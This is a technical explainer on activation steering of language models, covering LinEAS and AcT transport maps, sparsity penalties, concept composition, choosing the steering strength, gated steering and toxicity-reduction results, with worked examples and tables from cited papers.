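The model's own parameters stay frozen. Training changes only the slope ω and the shift β of each unit, which makes about 240,000 numbers for the 52 normalisation layers of Gemma2-2B. Let A′ be a unit's activations on the source sentences with all the maps switched on, and B its activations on the target sentences in the untouched model. The loss adds up a squared Wasserstein distance for every unit m in every layer ℓ:

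Loss = Σ_ℓ Σ_m W₂²(A′_ℓm, B_ℓm).

Each distance is the average of (z(i) − b(i))² over the n ranks, where z(i) and b(i) are the sorted values in A′ and B. Training by gradient descent requires the derivative of this average, and sorting might seem to stand in the way. But a small enough change in the activations leaves their order as it was, unless two of them are equal. The ranks therefore count as constants while the program computes the derivative, which is

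(2/n)(z(i) − b(i))

for the activation of rank i. Gradient descent pulls each activation towards the target value of the same rank. After every update the program sorts again, and the pairing may change.

The unit from the previous section has source activations 1, 2, 3 and 6 and target activations 2, 3, 5 and 6. If ω = 1 and β = 0, the four derivatives are −0.5, −0.5, −1 and 0. The derivative with respect to β is their sum, −2. The derivative with respect to ω is −4.5, the sum after multiplying each by its source activation. A step of size 0.01 changes the map to 1.045a + 0.02. Enough small steps bring it to the Linear-AcT line, 0.786a + 1.643, because with a single layer and an increasing line the two methods minimise the same quantity.

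With several layers, the two approaches give different results. In LinEAS, the derivative of the loss with respect to the first map's parameters includes that map's effect on every later distance, computed by back-propagation through the frozen layers. Training therefore makes the match slightly worse in one layer if this improves the others by more. In the two-layer example, the total loss is lowest when the first shift is −3.2 instead of −3.

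| Fitting | First shift | Second shift | Source after both maps | Squared distance, layer 1 | Squared distance, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 0 | 2, 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Separate | −3 | −3 | −3, 0 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Sequential, target also moved | −3 | −1.5 | −1.5, 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Sequential, target fixed | −3 | −0.5 | −0.5, 2.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Joint | −3.2 | −0.4 | −0.4, 2.4 | 1.04 | 0.16 |

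Most of the improvement over separate fitting comes from refitting the second map to the inputs it actually receives. Joint fitting with a fixed target adds little here, lowering the total from 1.25 to 1.20. Its advantage could be larger in a model with dozens of layers, where an early error can affect more of the later layers, but the example cannot show that.

The loss still compares each unit separately, so it does not penalise unrealistic combinations of values. A Sinkhorn divergence, an approximate transport distance between whole activation vectors, would penalise them. But Maiorca (2026), who co-authored LinEAS, reports in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* that summing the distances of single units worked better, probably because a few dozen sentences provide very little information about how thousands of units vary together. The sum as written also gives more weight to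 units with large activations, because doubling a unit's scale quadruples its squared distance.

### Leaving most units alone

The LinEAS loss has no term for how much the maps change the model. Many units differ slightly between two small samples by chance, and an unrestricted fit will correct those differences along with the real ones. LinEAS can therefore add a penalty for departing from the map that does nothing, which has ω = 1 and β = 0. For a list u of such departures within one layer (the values of ω − 1, for example), a sparse group penalty has the form

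λ₁ Σ|u_i| + λ_G √(Σ u_i²).

The first term acts on each unit separately and pushes small departures to zero. The second treats the layer as a group and can set all of its departures to zero together. The two λs that weight these terms are unrelated to the transport strength λ.

Ordinary gradient descent would seldom set a departure to exactly zero, because the penalty has a corner there and the updates tend to jump back and forth across it. A proximal update solves this by handling the penalty in a separate step. With step size η, the program first takes a gradient step on the transport loss alone, which gives provisional departures u′. It then moves each one towards zero by ηλ₁, stopping at zero:

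s_i = sign(u′_i) · max(|u′_i| − ηλ₁, 0).

Finally it shrinks the whole list by a common factor:

u = s · max(1 − ηλ_G/‖s‖, 0),

where ‖s‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of s. If s is already all zeros, it stays that way.

Suppose ηλ₁ = 0.1 and ηλ_G = 0.2, and a layer with three units has provisional departures 0.5, −0.08 and 0.2. The first operation gives 0.4, 0 and 0.1. This vector has length about 0.41, so the second operation roughly halves it, to 0.21, 0 and 0.05. If the departures are instead 0.12, −0.08 and 0.2, the first operation gives 0.02, 0 and 0.1. The length is now about 0.10, so the second operation sets all three to zero.

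The penalty partly automates the choice of where to intervene. On Qwen-7B, a language model from Alibaba, Rodriguez and colleagues could restrict the maps to about 1% of the units while keeping toxicity about as low. The user must still choose λ₁ and λ_G, because the loss doesn't directly determine how large they should be.

### The time and examples that joint fitting takes

With 32 example sentences, fitting took 4 seconds for ITI-C, 16 seconds for Linear-AcT and 564 seconds for LinEAS with 1,000 training steps. Rodriguez and colleagues also timed a reinforcement-learning baseline, which relies on a toxicity classifier to label the model's output, at 5,940 seconds. LinEAS took about 35 times as long to fit as Linear-AcT and about a tenth as long as the baseline. Once fitted, its maps have the same form as those of Linear-AcT and take no more compute to run.

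LinEAS takes longer to fit than Linear-AcT mostly because it repeatedly runs the whole model forwards and backwards. It must also hold intermediate values in memory for each backward run. Linear-AcT solves for each linear map directly and needs only forward runs. LinEAS therefore loses some of steering's advantage over fine-tuning, although it still trains few parameters.

For images, Rodriguez and colleagues used 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ in their paper, but in their documentation they recommend 50 steps at 10⁻³ as good enough for most purposes. They tested this on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. Their command for reducing toxicity in a small Qwen model uses plain stochastic gradient descent for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

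Training LinEAS for longer does not always improve it. On Qwen-7B, 100 steps reduced toxicity only mildly, while 10,000 steps gradually damaged the model's general performance. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this damage to overfitting, which is plausible with 32 sentences and hundreds of thousands of parameters. The number of steps therefore affects how strongly LinEAS steers, even before the user sets a transport strength.

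The number of sentences in each step also matters, and very small batches are risky. The documentation advises at least four sentences, and the toxicity command uses all 32 at once. If each step compared a single source sentence with the target distribution, the loss would be lowest when that sentence's activation equalled the target mean. Over many steps, training would pull every source activation towards that mean, and ω would fall towards zero. Larger batches contain information about the spread of the source, which weakens this pull.

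The longer fit seems to improve results. With 32 sentences, LinEAS reduced toxicity more than Linear-AcT on three of four language models, and participants in a small study preferred its images. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of joint fitting, because the two methods also differ in how they choose their targets, how far training runs towards the minimum, and sometimes which layers they steer.

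### Applying the maps of two concepts together

A user may want a story that involves both an elephant and football. If each concept has its own set of maps, the obvious approach is to apply both maps at every unit, one after the other. In an early preprint of the LinEAS paper, Rodriguez and colleagues tested this approach with Linear-AcT and LinEAS.

Gemma2-27B wrote 50 sentences about each of five concepts (day, night, elephant, football and fishing) and 50 about general situations. The general sentences were the source for all five concepts' maps. For each pair of concepts, the smaller Gemma2-2B then continued "Once upon a time" 200 times with both concepts' maps applied. Another language model, Qwen-7B-Instruct, judged whether each concept was present.

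| Measure | Linear-AcT | LinEAS | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present, using its own maps only | 0.82 | 0.73 (no penalty) | – |
| Given concept present, using both sets of maps | 0.17 | about 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Both concepts present, using both sets of maps | 0.013 | 0.16 (no penalty) to 0.19 (group penalty) | 0.17 |

For prompting, the model received a written instruction to include both concepts instead of any maps.

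Linear-AcT was better at inducing one concept but almost never produced two. Adding the second set of maps reduced the chance of finding a given concept from 0.82 to 0.17, so the two sets interfered with each other.

The formula for the lines suggests one source of interference. Let m_a be a unit's mean on the general sentences, and m₁ and m₂ its means on the sentences for the two concepts. The first map sends m_a to m₁. The second has slope ω₂ and was fitted to activations centred on m_a, but now it receives activations centred on m₁, which it sends to

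m₂ + ω₂(m₁ − m_a).

If ω₂ = 1, the two displacements add, and the unit overshoots the mean for the second concept by the full displacement for the first. If ω₂ is smaller, the second map erases part of the first map's effect. The result generally depends on the order of the maps, which is why Rodriguez and colleagues tested both orders. The slopes also multiply, so two maps that each reduce the spread to 60% together reduce it to 36%.

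Beyond these effects within one layer, combining the two sets also brings back the problem across layers that sequential fitting was meant to solve. Sequential fitting accounts for the other maps in the same set, but not for those in a second set. The football map for the tenth layer was fitted with the football maps running in the first nine layers, and adding the elephant maps changes its input again.

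LinEAS also trains its maps for each concept separately, so its better result needs another explanation. Rodriguez and colleagues had expected sparse maps to combine more easily, because two sparse sets have fewer units in common. The sparsity penalty helped, but LinEAS already reached 0.16 without it, so sparsity accounts for little of the difference from Linear-AcT.

Weaker maps could explain more of LinEAS's advantage at combining concepts, since LinEAS was weaker on single concepts and weaker maps distort each other's inputs less. To check this, both sets of Linear-AcT maps could be run at reduced strength until each concept alone appeared about 73% of the time. Without such a comparison, the test shows that LinEAS maps combine better at full strength, but not that joint fitting across layers is the reason.

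The advantage over prompting is slight. The 0.19 comes from the best of several penalty settings, and without a penalty LinEAS did marginally worse than the written instruction. Gemma2-2B is also a base model without instruction tuning, so it may not follow such requests well. Some pairs are inherently awkward, since a short passage has less reason to mention both day and night than both football and an elephant. Maiorca's later chapter on LinEAS lists experiments on toxicity, sparsity, images and the choice of layers, but none on composition.

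### Training two interventions in each other's presence

If separately trained interventions interfere because each one receives inputs that were absent from its training, training them together should help. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, using steering vectors instead of transport maps. They wanted a model to answer in a given language and behave in a given way, such as formally or humorously.

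For each attribute, the method computes a difference of means in every layer, scales it to length one, and keeps this direction d fixed. A gate sets how far to move the current activations h along d. This strength is w·h + b, with w and b learnt from examples, so it can be lower when the text already shows the desired behaviour. With two attributes, both gates take the same activations as input, and the model adds the two movements.

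Gurgurov and colleagues tried 126 combinations of language and behaviour on nine models. Their score, out of 100, is the harmonic mean of how well the answer meets each requirement and how relevant it is to the question, so failing one requirement lowers the whole score.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Constant strengths, tuned separately | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
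| Second gate trained with the first one active and fixed | 78.3 |
| Both gates trained together | 82.5 |

As in the two-layer example, most of the gain came from fitting the second intervention with the first already in place, and a smaller part came from adjusting both together. Jointly trained gates also lowered accuracy less than constant strengths did. Averaged over four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and two Llama models, accuracy was 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with jointly trained gates and 41.6% with constant strengths.

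Joint training uses example answers that show both attributes at once, while separate training uses answers that show only one, so some of the improvement may come from better-matched examples. The numbers also do not apply to transport maps, because gates that respond to the current activations are more flexible than AcT, which fits a straight line to each unit separately.

They do support the explanation that interventions which work alone can fail together because each changes the other's input. The corresponding experiment for LinEAS would train the maps for both concepts with a single loss, using target sentences that contain both concepts. Every new combination would then need its own examples and training run, whereas separately fitted maps could in principle be used for any pair.

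## Setting the transport strength, tested on concept induction

The transport strength λ is the fraction of the way that AcT moves each activation toward its mapped value. Lowering λ makes it possible to compare two sets of maps at equal effect, as the test of combined concepts called for, without fitting new ones.

### Moving activations part of the way

The formula comes from the mathematician Robert McCann, who used it in 1997 to study interacting gases. Suppose every grain of Monge's sand travels in a straight line at constant speed from its starting point a to its destination T(a), and arrives after one unit of time. At time λ it has covered the fraction λ of the displacement T(a) − a, so its position is

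T(a, λ) = a + λ(T(a) − a) = (1 − λ)a + λT(a).

Setting λ = 0.5 moves every source activation halfway to its target value. If the source activations lie near 0 and the target activations near 10, they all end up near 5, whereas an equal mixture of the two samples would have half its values near 0 and half near 10. The model may seldom produce values near 5 for either kind of text, so half strength is not necessarily safe.

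For the straight-line map T(a) = ωa + β, the formula becomes

T(a, λ) = [1 + λ(ω − 1)]a + λβ.

The factor in square brackets multiplies the spread of the activations. In the four-sample example, source activations of 1, 2, 3 and 6 and target activations of 2, 3, 5 and 6 give ω = 0.786 and β = 1.643. A source activation of 6 then moves to 6.18 at half strength and 6.36 at full strength.

| λ | Scale | Source activations after the move | Squared distance from target |
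|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.71, 2.61, 3.50, 6.18 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 2.43, 3.21, 4, 6.36 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 3.86, 4.43, 5, 6.71 | 1.50 |
| 4.67 | 0 | 7.67, 7.67, 7.67, 7.67 | 15.9 |
| 6 | −0.29 | 9.57, 9.29, 9.00, 8.14 | 26.2 |

Beyond λ = 1, the mean overshoots the target and the spread keeps shrinking. The spread reaches zero at λ = 1/(1 − ω) = 4.67, where every input gives the same output, and above that value the order of the activations reverses. If a unit has ω above 1, its spread grows with λ. For example, with ω = 1.5, λ = 3 multiplies the spread by 2.5.

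The last column follows a simple rule until the order reverses. The errors of a least-squares line are uncorrelated with any linear function of a, so the squared distance from the target splits into two parts:

(error left by the full map) + (1 − λ)² × (average squared move at full strength).

In the example, this is 0.34 + 1.16(1 − λ)², which is smallest at λ = 1. At λ = 2, the activations are as far from the target as they were without steering.

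### What λ = 1 means

Rodríguez and colleagues object that the multiplier α in earlier steering methods has no upper bound or clear meaning, whereas the transport strength λ runs from 0 to 1.

The two multipliers are the same for Mean-AcT, and the formula allows λ to exceed 1, so the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. The important difference is whether the vector's length reflects the distance between the two sets of activations. A difference of means is as long as the distance between the two means, so a multiplier of 1 shifts one mean onto the other. The classifier direction in ITI-C does not encode how far apart the sets are, so a multiplier of 1 has no special meaning there.

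Full transport (λ = 1) is also defined only in terms of the fitted samples. It brings each unit's pooled activations as close to the target sample as an increasing affine map can. It doesn't follow that the model's behaviour changes in proportion to λ, or that the desired behaviour is strongest at λ = 1.

Sequential fitting complicates the choice of strength because it fits each layer's maps with the earlier maps at full strength. In the two-layer example with a fixed target, shifts of −3 and −0.5 lower the second unit's mean from 4 to 1. Halving both shifts lowers it to 2.25, past the halfway point of 2.5. The overshoot occurs because the second layer cuts off a negative value at full strength, which cancels part of the first shift, but has no negative value to cut off at half strength. A user who chooses a strength well below 1 could refit the later layers' maps with the earlier maps at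 that strength.

### Why behaviour does not follow the strength in a straight line

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed the ordinary steering vector in a simplified language model where every word belongs to exactly one concept. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of the word z after contexts that express the concept, minus its average after contexts that don't. Adding α times the difference of means then changes the probability p(z) of each next word to a value proportional to

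p(z) · exp(αM(z)).

Suppose a model chooses between "goal", "match" and "forest", with probabilities 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90, and that M is 2, 1 and 0 for the three words. (Only the differences between these scores matter.)

| α | "goal" | "match" | "forest" | Both football words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
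| 3 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

As α increases, the total probability of the football words follows an S-shaped curve, while the probability of "match" rises and then falls. A word's probability rises as long as its score exceeds the average score under the steered probabilities. That average increases with α until only the highest-scoring word still gains. Strong steering therefore makes the concept more frequent but narrows the vocabulary.

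The example also shows why matching the target may not satisfy a user. If all football contexts shared one distribution of next words and all other contexts shared another, α = 1 would turn the second distribution exactly into the first, so football words would be as common as in real football text, here 26%. A user who only cares whether a passage is about football might well prefer α = 2.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, for α near zero, steering raises the model's average prediction error on its training text in proportion to α², with a coefficient equal to half the average variance of M. Doubling a small strength thus roughly doubles the steering effect and quadruples the added error. In real transformers the error eventually levels off as α grows, because normalisation layers limit the size of the activations and a large enough steering vector leaves the prompt with little influence.

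They tested these predictions on eleven language models. For each strength, a judge model checked 32 completions of each of 12 prompts for the concept. The curves were mostly S-shaped, except where punctuation marks became the most likely next tokens and the text became incoherent. The analysis covers adding a constant vector at one layer. Linear-AcT also rescales activations, and does so in dozens of layers, so only the general shapes of the curves can be expected to apply to it.

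### The concept-induction experiment

To find the strength at which the effect of AcT peaks, Rodríguez and colleagues induced seven concepts in Gemma2-2B: football, cloud, baby, church, book, flower and balloon. They took the definitions from WordNet, a database of English word senses. They fitted each concept's maps on 700 source and 700 target sentences, as described earlier for football, then generated 500 sentences with the steered model at each strength they tested.

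A second model, Llama3-8B-instruct, received each sentence with the WordNet definition and judged whether the sentence referred to the concept, even if the word was missing. The sentences' perplexity under Mistral-7B served as a check on fluency. For each method, Rodríguez and colleagues steered the layers that had worked best against toxicity, which were attention layers for ITI-C and the normalisation layers after each block for AcT.

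| Method | Strength with the best result | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-AcT | about 1 | Median concept presence 0.87, perplexity 8.5 |
| Mean-AcT | about 2.5 | Peak well beyond full transport |
| ITI-C | about 5 | Similar to Linear-AcT in presence and perplexity |

When λ exceeded 1, Linear-AcT's perplexity rose quickly and the concept appeared less often. This is good evidence that full transport (λ = 1) is a sensible setting for Linear-AcT, because the sweep included values above 1, where a higher peak could have appeared. It is weaker evidence that Linear-AcT produces better text, since a tuned ITI-C did about as well. Linear-AcT's practical advantage on this task was that it didn't require a search for a good strength.

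Mean-AcT's peak at 2.5 shows that λ = 1 is not always the best setting for a transport map. Rodríguez and colleagues think it peaks there because a pure shift approximates optimal transport poorly. At λ = 1 both forms of AcT move a unit's mean activation to the same value, so the difference must come from the rescaling. Sentences about one concept probably vary less than general text, which would make ω less than 1 for many units.

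Suppose a unit has mean 0 and standard deviation 2 on general text, and mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on football text. Linear-AcT with ω = 0.5 moves an activation of −2 to 1, within one standard deviation of the football mean. Mean-AcT moves it only to 0. Reaching 1 takes λ = 1.5, which also moves an activation of 2 to 5, three standard deviations above the football mean. The same slope ω = 0.5 would explain why Linear-AcT deteriorates soon after λ = 1, because the spread of activations shrinks to zero at λ = 2. The experiment did not test this explanation, and a judge that rewards exaggeration could also favour a stronger shift.

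In the published continuations of "Once upon a time", the unsteered story is about an old man who collects mushrooms in a forest. With the football maps at λ = 0.5, it is about a kind woman, and "Sarah loved to play soccer with her friends on Saturday mornings". At λ = 1, the text is no longer a story. It begins "the only way to watch football was on TV" and then covers the history of the sport in England. ITI-C at strength 5 produces the same opening sentence.

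Football was thus a detail in the text at half strength and the subject at full strength. The flower maps behaved similarly, producing text about an old man growing flowers at 0.5 and a botanical description at 1. With ITI-C at strength 10, the model still wrote readable sentences about football, but its text about clouds degenerated into repeated word fragments. These are single examples, and the experiment covers only concrete nouns in one small model.

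### How much the best strength varies

Rodríguez and colleagues also searched for the best strength in their experiments on toxicity and truthfulness. For ITI-C, the best strength depended on the task, the model and the type of layer.

| Task and model | Attention | Normalisation after each block | All normalisation | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Gemma2-2B | 8 | 13 | – | 1 |
| Toxicity, Llama3-8B | 3 | – | – | 1 |
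| Truthfulness, Gemma2-2B | 5 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Truthfulness, Llama3-8B | 1 | – | 3 | 2 |
| Concept induction, Gemma2-2B | about 5 | – | – | – |

The range from 1 to 13 slightly overstates how much the useful strength varies. In the feed-forward layers, a strength of 1 left toxicity about the same, so those entries mean that no acceptable strength worked. The useful settings still differ severalfold, and a poor choice can do harm. In the truthfulness sweeps, which ran from 1 to 15, some strengths more than halved accuracy on the MMLU exam. The values for image generators also differed, at 2 for one model and 1 for another.

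The best strength for AcT was 1 almost everywhere. The exceptions were in the feed-forward layers of Llama3-8B, where Mean-AcT did best at 0.9 and Linear-AcT at 0.8 under the limit on perplexity, and on Gemma2-2B, where one set of Linear-AcT maps that Rodríguez and colleagues had fitted simultaneously did best at 0.9. A best value of 1 is informative here because the search for concept induction also covered higher strengths. If a search stops at 1, the same result could mean that steering was still improving at that strength.

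### Fixing the strength in the model's weights

Once a user has chosen λ, the map has a single slope ω̃ = 1 + λ(ω − 1) and a single shift λβ. A program can merge it into the preceding layer in the same way as a full-strength map without limits, so that a layer computing γx + δ now computes

ω̃γx + (ω̃δ + λβ),

and the steered model needs no more memory or computation than the original. In the four-sample example at λ = 0.5, ω̃ is 0.893 and λβ is 0.821. A layer that computes 2x + 1 becomes 1.786x + 1.714. For x = 2.5 the original layer gives 6 and the modified one gives 6.18, as the interpolation requires. A layer without a constant term needs one added.

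Keeping λ adjustable requires a separate map, which adds a little computation at run time, and the program must also store ω and β. For the 52 normalisation layers of Gemma2-2B, these take up 0.91 MB, and storing the limits of the transport support doubles that. The separate map is worth this overhead when users want a slider, or when one running model serves people who have chosen different strengths. Someone who rarely changes λ can overwrite the weights each time, provided they kept the originals.

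### A strength that depends on the input

A single λ treats every token alike, including tokens in text that needs no correction. The bell-shaped curve for single words suggests another drawback, because Taimeskhanov and colleagues find that the position of its peak varies with the context. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, propose a gate, a number h between 0 and 1 that sets the strength separately for each token t and each layer:

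T_gated(t) = (1 − h(t)) · t + h(t) · T(t; λ).

Here t is the list of all the token's activations in that layer. If T is an interpolated transport map, the effective strength is λh(t). With λ = 1, the activation of 6 in the four-sample example becomes 6.32 when h = 0.9 and 6.04 when h = 0.1.

The gate is a logistic regression trained to distinguish source sentences, which show the unwanted behaviour, from control sentences, which steering should leave alone. It is trained on each sentence's activations, averaged over the tokens and then reduced to the five main directions of variation among the averages. Its estimate of the probability that a token resembles the source serves as h. If the target is broad, such as harmless text in general, the controls can be the same sort of text. If the target is narrow, such as a set of refusals, the controls must be a separate set, or the gate would not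 learn to leave ordinary text alone.

If a layer's classifier is unreliable, the program can skip the layer or multiply h by 2A − 1, where A is the classifier's accuracy on held-out sentences. This factor is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested gates on three steering methods, including the jointly fitted LinEAS maps of Rodriguez and colleagues, using 32 sentences per set. For each method, they picked the strength that gave the least toxicity without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations.

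| Method | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAA, fixed strength | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA, gated | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| ITI, fixed strength | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| ITI, gated | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| LinEAS, fixed strength | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS, gated | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |

The gate reduced toxicity in all nine comparisons, and for LinEAS it more than halved the rate on the two smaller models. However, the fixed and gated versions of LinEAS did not do equal damage. On Gemma, the fixed version left perplexity unchanged at 14.8, while the gated version raised it to 15.5 and so used much more of the allowed increase in perplexity. The curves over the whole range of strengths also show an advantage for gating, so the choice of a single point is unlikely to explain the gain.

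Both measures of damage use harmless text, where a good gate hardly intervenes, so they barely measure the quality of what the model writes while the gate is open. In a demonstration that steered a model away from bananas, the gated versions kept an unrelated story coherent, while constant strengths turned it into computer code or an ancient Chinese text. With all three gated methods, the continuation about a monkey's breakfast avoided bananas but was garbled.

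The classifier is trained on averages over sentences but applied to single tokens. On 600 new comments, averaged like the training sentences, its probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the comments it scored at 0.7 were toxic. Within toxic comments, it ranked a token that people had marked as toxic above an unmarked one 70% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It therefore roughly locates the toxic tokens, but some of the steering still falls on harmless words.

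Gated steering worked better with λ above 1, even though λ = 1 should already give full transport. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues explain that the maps close the gap between sentence averages, while the gate selects individual tokens that lie further apart. On Gemma, the means of tokens with h above 0.75 and tokens with h below 0.25 were 2.84 times as far apart as the sentence averages, so they conclude that λ should be about 2.84.

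That ratio is probably too high. Splitting any scattered set of tokens by the extremes of a classifier's score produces two groups with distant means, even if all the tokens come from the same kind of text. A simpler reason to raise λ is that a gate averaging 0.5 halves the strength. At λ = 2.84, a fully open gate reverses the order of activations in every unit with ω below 0.65. The demonstrations used λ = 2.

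The gate can also be trained together with the LinEAS maps. The transport loss alone would open the gate for every token, so training adds a penalty on changes to the control sentences. Joint training lowered toxicity on Gemma further, to between 0.9% and 1.6% depending on the form of the gate, but on the Qwen models it did not consistently improve on the separately trained gate.

A gate depends on the current token, so the program can't merge the map into the weights. The smaller Qwen model, generating one text at a time on an A100 GPU, produced 26.9 tokens per second without steering, 26.2 with constant vectors and 24.9 with gated ones.

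### Choosing λ on held-out data

Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps damage within a limit. For transport maps, the search could go as follows.

1. Set aside two groups of prompts that played no part in fitting the maps, one for choosing λ and one for the final test. Include ordinary prompts as well as those that call for steering.
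2. Decide how to measure the wanted behaviour, and how much damage is acceptable, such as a rise of less than one point in perplexity on Wikipedia.
3. For Linear-AcT, try strengths such as 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5. Extend the range to about 3 for Mean-AcT or a gated map. For a vector of arbitrary length, keep doubling the strength until the text breaks down.
4. At each strength, generate several sets of continuations with different random seeds, and measure both the behaviour and the damage. Read some of the text too, since a judge model may accept repetitive sentences that mention the right concept.
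5. Discard the strengths that exceed the damage limit and take the one with the greatest effect among the rest. If several are within the variation between seeds, take the smallest.
6. Measure the chosen strength once on the final test prompts and report that result. The score from the search is too optimistic, especially for a method with many strengths to choose from.

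## Reducing toxicity and raising truthfulness in language models

Rodríguez and colleagues first tested AcT on toxicity in Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B. They compared maps that only shift activations with maps that also rescale them, which is the most important comparison for the theory. They then tried to make both models less likely to repeat popular misconceptions.

### How the toxicity test works

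RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of prompts that tend to elicit toxic text from language models. Rodríguez and colleagues drew 1,000 of them at random, had the steered model continue each one, and scored the continuations with a toxicity classifier built on RoBERTa, a small language model. They also prompted Llama3-8B-instruct to judge whether each continuation was toxic, and counted it as toxic if the model gave "yes" a higher score than "no".

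A low toxicity score doesn't by itself show that steering worked, because a model that produces gibberish will usually score low too. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, an early version of the LinEAS paper, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) report that adding CAA's steering vectors in every layer of DeepSeek-7B cut toxicity from 4.30% to 0.07%. But perplexity on Wikipedia rose above 1,000, and MMLU accuracy fell to 23%, no better than guessing.

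In the AcT experiments, Rodríguez and colleagues therefore also measured the steered model's perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, the perplexity of its continuations under Mistral-7B, and its MMLU accuracy. For each method, they reported the strength with the lowest classifier score among those that raised Wikipedia perplexity by less than one point.

### Does rescaling reduce toxicity more than shifting?

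The table gives the results for each method in its best type of layer, with the variation over five runs.

| Model and method | Toxic, classifier (%) | Toxic, judge (%) | Wikipedia perplexity | Output perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, no steering | 4.17 ± 0.32 | 13.42 | 13.98 | 6.68 | 53.1 |
| ITI-C | 0.74 ± 0.18 | 5.36 | 14.90 | 7.44 | 52.6 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.54 ± 0.44 | 4.10 | 14.21 | 7.59 | 51.6 |
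| Linear-AcT | 0.56 ± 0.21 | 4.14 | 14.79 | 7.99 | 51.3 |
| Llama3-8B, no steering | 5.80 | 15.00 | 9.06 | 5.68 | 65.3 |
| ITI-C | 1.60 ± 0.22 | 6.53 | 9.48 | 6.17 | 64.7 |
| Mean-AcT | 1.38 ± 0.17 | 5.60 | 9.56 | 6.36 | 64.7 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.35 ± 0.39 | 6.68 | 9.56 | 6.28 | 64.5 |

Linear-AcT, Mean-AcT and ITI-C clearly reduced toxicity in both Gemma and Llama. Out of 1,000 continuations, unsteered Gemma wrote about 42 toxic ones, compared with 6 under Linear-AcT, 5 under Mean-AcT and 7 under ITI-C. For Llama, the count fell from 58 to 14, 14 and 16, respectively. AurA was less effective, leaving about 21 toxic continuations for Gemma and 19 for Llama, and ActAdd made almost no difference.

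Linear-AcT reduced Gemma's toxicity by a factor of 7.5 according to the classifier, but only 3.2 according to the judge model, from about 134 toxic continuations in 1,000 to 41. Throughout, the judge model labeled more text as toxic than the classifier did.

The differences between the three methods are too small for the experiment to resolve. If the figures after ± are standard deviations over the five runs, the standard error of the difference between Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT on Gemma is

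√((0.44² + 0.21²)/5) ≈ 0.22 percentage points,

about eleven times the observed difference of 0.02. Either method could really be better by some four continuations in 1,000. The gap between Linear-AcT and ITI-C, 0.18 points, is about one and a half standard errors. Telling a true rate of 0.56% from one of 0.74% with 80% probability would take about 31,000 continuations per method, and the experiment had 5,000.

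Results for other layers don't support rescaling either. Across both models and every type of layer, there are five comparisons between the two forms of AcT. Linear-AcT gave lower toxicity in two and Mean-AcT in two, with one tie, and the largest gap was 0.16 points. Wikipedia perplexity was higher under Linear-AcT in four of the five and equal in the other. If mismatched spreads did serious harm, Linear-AcT should have steered better or damaged the model less, but it did neither in these toxicity tests. One possible reason is that a slope learnt from variation between sentences does not suit the tokens within them.

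Rescaling did help a little with diversity. Self-BLEU measures how much the word sequences in each continuation overlap with those in the others, and equals 1 if all the continuations are identical. It was 0.130 without steering, 0.134 with Linear-AcT, 0.140 with Mean-AcT and 0.144 with ITI-C. These values varied by only 0.002 or 0.003 between runs, so the ordering is probably real, though a reader would be unlikely to notice differences this small.

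### LinEAS on four models with 32 examples

In the LinEAS paper, Rodríguez and colleagues fitted their maps on just 32 toxic and 32 harmless online comments. They kept the same classifier and added a harder test, Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), whose 2,546 prompts are designed to provoke abusive output.

The reinforcement-learning baseline has an unfair advantage here because its reward comes from the same classifier that scores the results. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations for each method when applied to the type of layer where it works best overall.

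| Model and prompts | No steering | ITI-C | Linear-AcT | LinEAS | Trained on the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, RealToxicityPrompts | 3.00 | 1.87 | 1.50 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Qwen-1.5B, TET | 23.09 | 18.16 | 13.88 | 12.70 | 7.94 |
| Gemma2-2B, RealToxicityPrompts | 4.00 | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Gemma2-2B, TET | 13.39 | 7.15 | 7.76 | 4.02 | 3.47 |
| DeepSeek-7B, RealToxicityPrompts | 4.30 | 2.83 | 2.23 | 2.30 | 1.97 |
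| DeepSeek-7B, TET | 18.62 | 15.18 | 11.08 | 12.09 | 5.07 |
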